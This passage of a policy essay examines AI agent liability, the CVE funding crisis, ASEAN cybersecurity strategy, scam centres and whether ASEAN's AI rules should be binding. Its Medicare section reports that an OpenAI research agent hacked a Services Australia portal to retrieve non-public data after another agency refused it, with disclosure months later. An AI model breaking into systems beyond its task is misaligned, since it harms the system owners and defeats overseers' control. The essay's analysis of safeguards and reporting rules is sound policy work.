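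Some members suggested that anyone who builds or uses an agent has accepted the risk, because everyone knows agents behave unpredictably. The argument is appealing, but it goes too far if it means Alice is liable for a break-in she took sensible steps to prevent.

The alternative is strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm even if it took every precaution. Victims would no longer have to work out which part of a complicated system failed. The objections were that companies might face unlimited claims, and that strict liability would treat careful developers the same as careless ones. The group discussed compromises, such as capping damages or limiting strict liability to high-risk or consumer uses, but did not settle on one. Singapore's existing product liability rules do not cover losses from AI, but the EU's expanded rules will for products that reach the market after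 9 December 2026.

The three controls in the commentary may matter here. The group generally thought that a company with inadequate safeguards in the area it controls would fall short of the standard of care. A judge could plausibly consult IMDA's framework to decide what was adequate, and a firm that kept no logs would then struggle to defend itself. But if every company followed the guidance and the agent still caused harm, a victim who relied on negligence might get no compensation.

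### The Medicare portal

Something close to Alice's case happened within weeks. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it hacked the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later reported that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

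Better access control might well have prevented this. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. If it had been limited to reading approved websites, it probably could not have broken in. The portal was also at fault because it would carry out instructions from anyone who used its public interface, without requiring a password. IMDA recommends, as a guardrail, an alert when an agent attempts unauthorised access, and the failed attempt on the first government body might have triggered one.

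Traceability worked, but slowly. Logs do little for the victim of a break-in unless someone reads them and is required to tell the victim. OpenAI found the break-in during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it must have kept usable records. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, nearly two months after it happened. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's inbox for tips from the public, and staff there noticed the email the next day. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent.

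The case was easier than Alice's in one respect, because the agent was OpenAI's own and ran inside the company. There was no customer to share the blame, and it was clear where to send the complaint. It was still unclear what OpenAI owed. A negligence claim compensates for loss, and the government might have little to claim beyond the cost of investigating and repairing the portal. Liability under computer crime laws usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and no person seems to have intended the break-in. IMDA's working group had left criminal law out of its discussions.

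Australia responded by planning binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reported that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, which addresses the delay. Another concerned options for a "failure to prevent" offence. In other areas of law, such offences punish an organisation for not stopping wrongdoing on its behalf, though organisations that took proper precautions often have a defence. A version for AI agents could avoid the problem of intent, and would give companies a strong reason to adopt controls like those Hemrajani and Monteiro recommend. The government also plans a regulator with enforcement powers, according to Dunya News' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

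### Decisions that stay with people

Hemrajani takes a firmer line on diplomacy. In *The Role of AI in Modern Diplomacy* (2025), she and Rick Tan, a lieutenant in Singapore's navy, insist that "the final judgment must remain with diplomats".

The two are otherwise fairly enthusiastic about AI, which they expect to help with translation, drafting and early warning of conflicts. They describe how the UN used a platform called Remesh to consult up to 1,000 Libyans at a time during peace talks. They want people to make the decisions because diplomacy depends on trust and empathy, as in Henry Kissinger's talks with Zhou Enlai in the 1970s. Their other reason is that adversaries could corrupt an AI system so that it recommends a bad strategy or misreads the other side's intentions.

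Hemrajani and Tan also cite a finding that LLaMA, Meta's language model, chose force in 45% of simulations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they do not say how often human players chose force in the same scenarios, and newer models may behave differently.

Hemrajani repeated the main point in June 2026. *AI reshaping diplomacy*, a Bloomberg Opinion column (Vaswani, 2026), quoted her as saying that "you have to keep humans in the loop" in a high-stakes field like diplomacy, because bad data or hacking could lead to strategic miscalculation. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, who had built himself an AI tool to search his speeches and other papers, made the similar point that "you can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability."

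In Hemrajani's commentary on agents, safeguards depend on autonomy. A system that only suggests a negotiating position has very little autonomy, so that principle does not explain why she still wants a diplomat to make the decision. The two positions are consistent if oversight also depends on the stakes, as it does in IMDA's framework, though she does not state such a rule in either commentary. Nuclear decisions, which she wrote about for RSIS in April 2025, would be the clearest case for human approval under that rule, because nobody can reverse a launch.

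But human approval only partly addresses her worry about hacking. A diplomat who sees only a corrupted system's summary may approve a terrible recommendation in good faith. Tracking how often people overrule the system, as IMDA suggests, would not help much, because a foreign ministry makes too few such decisions for the rate to be meaningful. The diplomat would need to read at least some of the original cables and have enough time to do so.

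## Cooperation between ASEAN states on cyber threats and AI

Companies rely on other people to find the flaws in the software they buy, and most of the world looks these flaws up in a single American registry. In *The CVE Funding Crisis* (2025), Hemrajani and Davis Zheng, a research assistant at her centre, proposed that Singapore and its neighbours keep their own database, mirrored across the region. This is Hemrajani's most concrete proposal for cooperation within ASEAN.

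### A shared register of software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number. A researcher who finds a flaw sends proof to MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the programme, or to one of the other organisations around the world that can issue numbers, such as Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. The flaw then appears in a free public list, where users of the software can find it and look for a fix. Hemrajani and Zheng compare the numbers to car registrations, without which the police could not keep track of vehicles.

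The US government pays for all this through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that the money would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. The extension lasted eleven months, so when Hemrajani and Zheng wrote, nobody had promised funding beyond March 2026. They also had a local reason to worry. UNC3886, an espionage group with links to China, had tried to attack critical infrastructure in Singapore, and it often gets in through flaws in common business software.

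Hemrajani and Zheng doubt that some people's proposal to hand the registry to the United Nations would work, because CVE depends more on companies and private researchers than on governments. They also object to a proposal to move it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, because moving the programme to another international non-profit would bring costs and administrative work. Singapore can't run a database alone either, since a small country does not find enough flaws to make one useful. They therefore suggest a decentralised database, with Singapore as one of several hosts and copies in partner countries. The members would share the cost of maintenance, and if one host failed, the others would keep running.

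The objection to the UN also applies to ASEAN, since both are organisations of governments. A Southeast Asian database would need the same companies and researchers to contribute, and few of them have a reason to report to ASEAN first.

The bigger problem is that a mirror only copies what someone else has published. If the contract had lapsed on 16 April 2025, no ASEAN copy would have included a flaw found on the 20th. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reports that MITRE told the security journalist Brian Krebs that the CVE website would stay online without funding but would add nothing new. A mirror would therefore have protected only the existing entries, which MITRE expected to keep online anyway.

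O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reported a forecast of 96,000 new CVE entries for 2026, an increase driven by AI-assisted research. At that rate, a mirror that stopped receiving updates would fall about 8,000 flaws behind in a month. In a later version of the commentary, RSIS's *The CVE Defunding Scare*, Hemrajani and Zheng add that adversaries can use AI to exploit a newly disclosed flaw within hours.

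The later version also likens the proposed database to the one the EU's cybersecurity agency launched in May 2025 to reduce its reliance on MITRE. This is a more useful model if it means that ASEAN would take in reports and issue numbers itself. But separate registries can give the same flaw different names. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, warned Lyons, a reporter at The Register, about such "split-standards", which defeat the purpose of having one reference number per flaw. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reported that Luxembourg's incident response centre has tried to avoid this problem with a decentralised numbering scheme. It would be cheaper for ASEAN to join such a scheme than to build one.

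Trust would be harder to arrange. Hemrajani and Zheng hope that a shared database would build confidence between ASEAN members. A database that only copied public data would require little trust, so it would probably not build much. Members would need far more trust to share an office that receives reports of flaws before a fix exists, because such a flaw can be worth millions of dollars to criminals and is just as useful to a spy agency. A researcher in Singapore might reasonably hesitate to report one to a system that ten other governments can read.

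### What happened after March 2026

The funding did not run out. CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and that the programme's board had heard in January that there would be "no funding cliff in March". Pete Allor, a board member, understood that CVE had previously competed for leftover money in CISA's budget and now had a protected place in it.

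This weakens the case for an urgent replacement, but the dependence that worried Hemrajani and Zheng remains. The contract is secret even from the board, which mostly advises while MITRE makes the final decisions. MITRE has refused one member's repeated requests to see the contract. A government in Southeast Asia therefore can't check how long the funding will last or what would end it.

American legislators have considered writing CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability programme into law through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning against rules that could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Governments often defend soft law on AI with the same argument. In this case, though, foreigners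 would find a statute easier to rely on than an unpublished contract.

Southeast Asian governments might benefit more from influencing how CVE works than from building their own version of it. CISA has promised to improve the representation of governments and organisations outside the United States, and Allor said that at least three countries outside the EU had complained about the current arrangement. The EU's cybersecurity agency runs a separate database while remaining part of the CVE programme.

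### ASEAN's plans for 2026–2030

ASEAN has not adopted the mirrored database, but some of its plans are similar. The *Cybersecurity Cooperation Strategy 2026–2030* (ASEAN, 2026) lists potential initiatives that include a regional repository of information on threats and incidents, and a guideline on reporting vulnerabilities with a procedure for keeping reports confidential. The guideline may prove more valuable than the repository because it deals with flaws that are not yet public, which a mirrored database cannot do.

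The ASEAN Regional CERT, a computer emergency response team whose physical facility opened in October 2024, is the natural body to do this work. National teams already deal with attacks in their own countries. The regional team is meant to pass information between them, coordinate in a crisis and run training. ASEAN also wants it to build links with companies and with teams in other regions.

The strategy is soft law throughout. It refers to the UN's 11 voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace and reaffirms the principle of non-intervention. Many of its initiatives are to study or "consider" something. For example, ASEAN will study whether to have a common security baseline and whether one committee should coordinate all its cyber work.

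By its own count, ASEAN had completed 17 of the 19 initiatives in its previous strategy by June 2025 and partly completed the other two. Most of the completed ones were training programmes, guidelines, dialogues and new institutions. One of the two unfinished initiatives was a framework for coordinating the protection of critical infrastructure, which requires more work from governments than a workshop does. Members' laws are also at different stages. Cambodia and Laos had only draft cybersecurity laws when ASEAN compiled its list, the Philippine bill on critical infrastructure was still before Congress, and the list has no entry for Myanmar or Timor-Leste.

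### What ASEAN and Japan could learn from each other

Hemrajani had looked at these differences in August 2024 with Mae Chow, a research assistant at the National University of Singapore. In Fulcrum's *Strengthening ASEAN-Japan Cybersecurity Cooperation*, they argue that Japan and ASEAN should work as partners and learn from each other. Until then, help had mostly gone from Japan to ASEAN. Japan supports a training centre in Thailand, which had taught 2,741 officials by July 2025, according to ASEAN. It also paid for a project in Vietnam that trained investigators and installed defences against attacks that flood a website with traffic.

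They present evidence that Japan is weaker in cybersecurity than its role as a donor suggests. They combined three indices of national readiness and found that only Malaysia and Singapore counted as cyber ready. Japan scored 63.74 on one of the indices, the National Cyber Security Index, and came fifth in their comparison, behind Thailand and Indonesia. In a survey by the technology company Cisco, 24% of Japanese firms were at the "beginner" level, against 11% or less in Singapore, the Philippines, Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand and Indonesia.

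Hemrajani and Chow conclude that Japan could advise on national strategy, while Thailand and Vietnam could share their experience of responding to incidents. Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore scored higher than Japan on protecting essential services. ASEAN members could also contribute intelligence on local threats.

These rankings are weak evidence of how well countries can withstand cyberattacks. The National Cyber Security Index mostly records whether a country has the right laws, agencies and procedures, rather than whether these work. Indonesia scored well for protecting essential services, but in June 2024, two months before the article appeared, ransomware hit its government's temporary national data centre. Cisco's figures come from a survey of more than 8,000 business security leaders, and a cautious manager in Tokyo may rate the same defences lower than a confident one in Jakarta.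 The sources also disagree. Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam had the largest shares of "mature" companies in Cisco's survey, but none of them counted as cyber ready in the combined ranking.

The case for two-way exchange still holds even if ASEAN members are no better than Japan overall, because a Thai response team that has dealt with a particular criminal group knows things that a better-funded Japanese team does not. But exchange requires governments to admit successful attacks against them, and many would rather not.

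### Scam centres and non-interference

Governments are even less willing to share information when the criminals have protectors at home. Scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos defraud people around the world, often using workers whom traffickers tricked or forced into the job. DW's *ASEAN members closing ranks as cyberscam threat escalates* (2026) cites a UN estimate that people worldwide lost between $88 billion and $114 billion to cyber scams in 2025. Many of the scammers operate from Southeast Asia.

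In July 2025 the Lowy Institute published *Can Malaysia nudge ASEAN beyond non-interference to tackle the scam crisis in Myanmar?* by Hemrajani and Liu Weiyi, a master's student at RSIS. Malaysia chaired ASEAN at the time. Hemrajani and Liu saw ASEAN's principle that members do not intervene in each other's internal affairs as clashing with the urgent need for a coordinated response to transnational crime.

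The Online Citizen's *Myanmar junta condemns one-sided ASEAN statement on violence* (2023) reported that when ASEAN leaders called on Myanmar's military in 2023 to stop attacks on civilians, the junta replied that ASEAN should "strictly adhere" to its charter, especially on non-interference. Any government could give the same reply to avoid its neighbours' questions about a scam compound.

It also makes promises hard to check. Geopolitical Monitor describes an October 2025 raid on KK Park, a scam compound in Myanmar protected by a local militia, the Karen Border Guard Force. The authorities reportedly arranged the raid with the militia's leaders in advance, and the scams continued afterwards. ASEAN had no way to verify what the raid achieved.

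There are still reasons to keep the principle of non-interference. It has helped hold together a group that includes democracies, one-party states and a military-backed government, and Thailand can't police the Myanmar side of the border without some cooperation from whoever controls it. In August 2026 Thailand and Myanmar agreed to act against scam centres along the border, exchange information and disrupt the flow of money. Non-interference allows this agreement because both governments consented to it, but how well it works depends on Myanmar's willingness to carry it out.

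Hemrajani told DW that the region should dismantle the leadership, finances and infrastructure of the scam syndicates, "not just arrest money mules or raid individual scam compounds". She wants closer scrutiny of high-risk corporate structures and tougher action on money laundering. She also recommended that ASEAN impose sanctions on business groups linked to the scams, as the United States has done.

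Her proposal targets companies rather than governments, so it is formally a modest exception to non-interference. But some of these companies are close to governments, and because ASEAN decides by consensus, a member could block sanctions on a conglomerate that its own politicians depend on.

American sanctions seem to have had some effect. In October 2025 the United States sanctioned 146 people and companies connected to Prince Group, one of Cambodia's largest conglomerates, and charged its chairman, Chen Zhi. Cambodia later revoked his citizenship and extradited him to China. In August 2026 Cambodia withdrew the licences of three commercial banks, all of which the United States had sanctioned. China was also pressing Cambodia, so the sanctions may not be the only cause. Sanctions also work because most banks can't risk losing access to the American financial system, and ASEAN has no equivalent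 threat to make.

A more practical version might start with willing countries. Singapore is a financial centre, so losing the ability to bank or own property there would matter to a conglomerate. In August 2026, Singapore introduced a bill that includes tighter restrictions on financial, telecommunications and online services for suspected scammers. If Malaysia and Thailand passed similar rules and shared their lists of names, they could achieve much of what Hemrajani wants without needing votes from Cambodia or Myanmar.

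### Should ASEAN's AI rules be binding?

Consensus also limits what ASEAN can do about AI. Analysts disagree about how long the ASEAN Guide should stay voluntary.

In *Beyond the Guide* (Fulcrum, 2024), Ngo Di Lan, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, welcomed the ASEAN Guide but thought it might not be enough. He called for talks on a binding treaty or a code of conduct for high-risk AI. He was most worried about weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, which the Guide does not cover. He also wanted the agreement to cover algorithmic bias and the use of the most advanced models in critical decisions. He accepted that such an agreement would be far harder to negotiate than voluntary guidance.

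Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano, Hemrajani's colleague at RSIS, is more patient with soft law. In *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance*, Trajano (2025) explains it as a response to uneven capacity. Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos had no national AI strategy or dedicated agency when she wrote, and ASEAN has no parliament to legislate for them. Voluntary guidance lets them take part while they catch up. She also thinks Singapore's light rules help it compete and make agreements with countries outside the region.

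But Trajano thinks binding regulation should follow once a country is ready, and that Singapore is ready now. She argues that Singapore risks setting a bad example if it does not lead. Gaps in the law leave room for bad actors, and unclear rules make disputes over AI harder to resolve.

Limited capacity is a good argument against one demanding law for all eleven members, because a country with no AI regulator would either ignore the law or enforce it arbitrarily. It is a weaker argument against narrow rules, such as a duty to tell neighbouring governments about a serious AI incident, which would require very few staff. ASEAN's charter also allows some members to go ahead first on economic commitments, provided that every member agrees to the arrangement. Military AI, where Ngo would begin, looks like the hardest place to start, because governments guard their defence plans closely.

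Some members already have binding rules that apply to AI. Trajano reports that Indonesian law treats AI as an "electronic agent" and makes the operator liable unless the user was negligent. This gives an injured person a clearer starting point for a claim than Singapore's law does. The Philippines requires organisations to register automated processing of personal data, and its election commission required transparency about AI in campaigns. Thailand was considering a decree that would ban some uses, require registration of high-risk systems and penalise companies that did not comply.

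When Trajano wrote in September 2025, no ASEAN member had passed a dedicated AI law. Vietnam passed one that December, with duties that depend on a system's risk, and it took effect in March 2026. Vietnam legislated before Singapore even though it was behind Singapore in AI governance, perhaps because it saw a law as a way to promote its industry as well as to control it. A company that sells across the region now faces binding rules in Vietnam and voluntary ones in Singapore.

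### The AI Safety Network and Singapore's year as chair

The ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE), ASEAN's newest institution for AI, does not settle the dispute. It comes from a declaration that Malaysia sponsored. In the cybersecurity strategy, ASEAN connects the network with three goals: building safety into new technology from the start, raising awareness of the risks of AI and quantum computing, and closing gaps between ASEAN's own bodies. The network could pool expertise, which would help members that can't afford to test advanced models themselves, but it has no power to make a developer fix a model or withdraw it from the market.

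Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027 and hopes to align the region's approaches, but its power to do so will be limited. The chair sets priorities and hosts meetings but cannot outvote other members. Singapore would find it easiest to build on the ASEAN Guide, since much of the Guide came from its own framework, but this would do little to close the gap between Vietnam's law and the other members' guidance. Agreeing on shared definitions of "high risk" and "serious incident" would help more, because each country could use them in either a statute or a voluntary code.

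As part of its cybersecurity strategy, ASEAN is considering a common template for reporting incidents and channels for states to warn each other or ask for help. Singapore could begin by proposing that both cover incidents involving AI agents, so that a government would not have to wait months, as Australia did, to learn that an agent had broken into its website.
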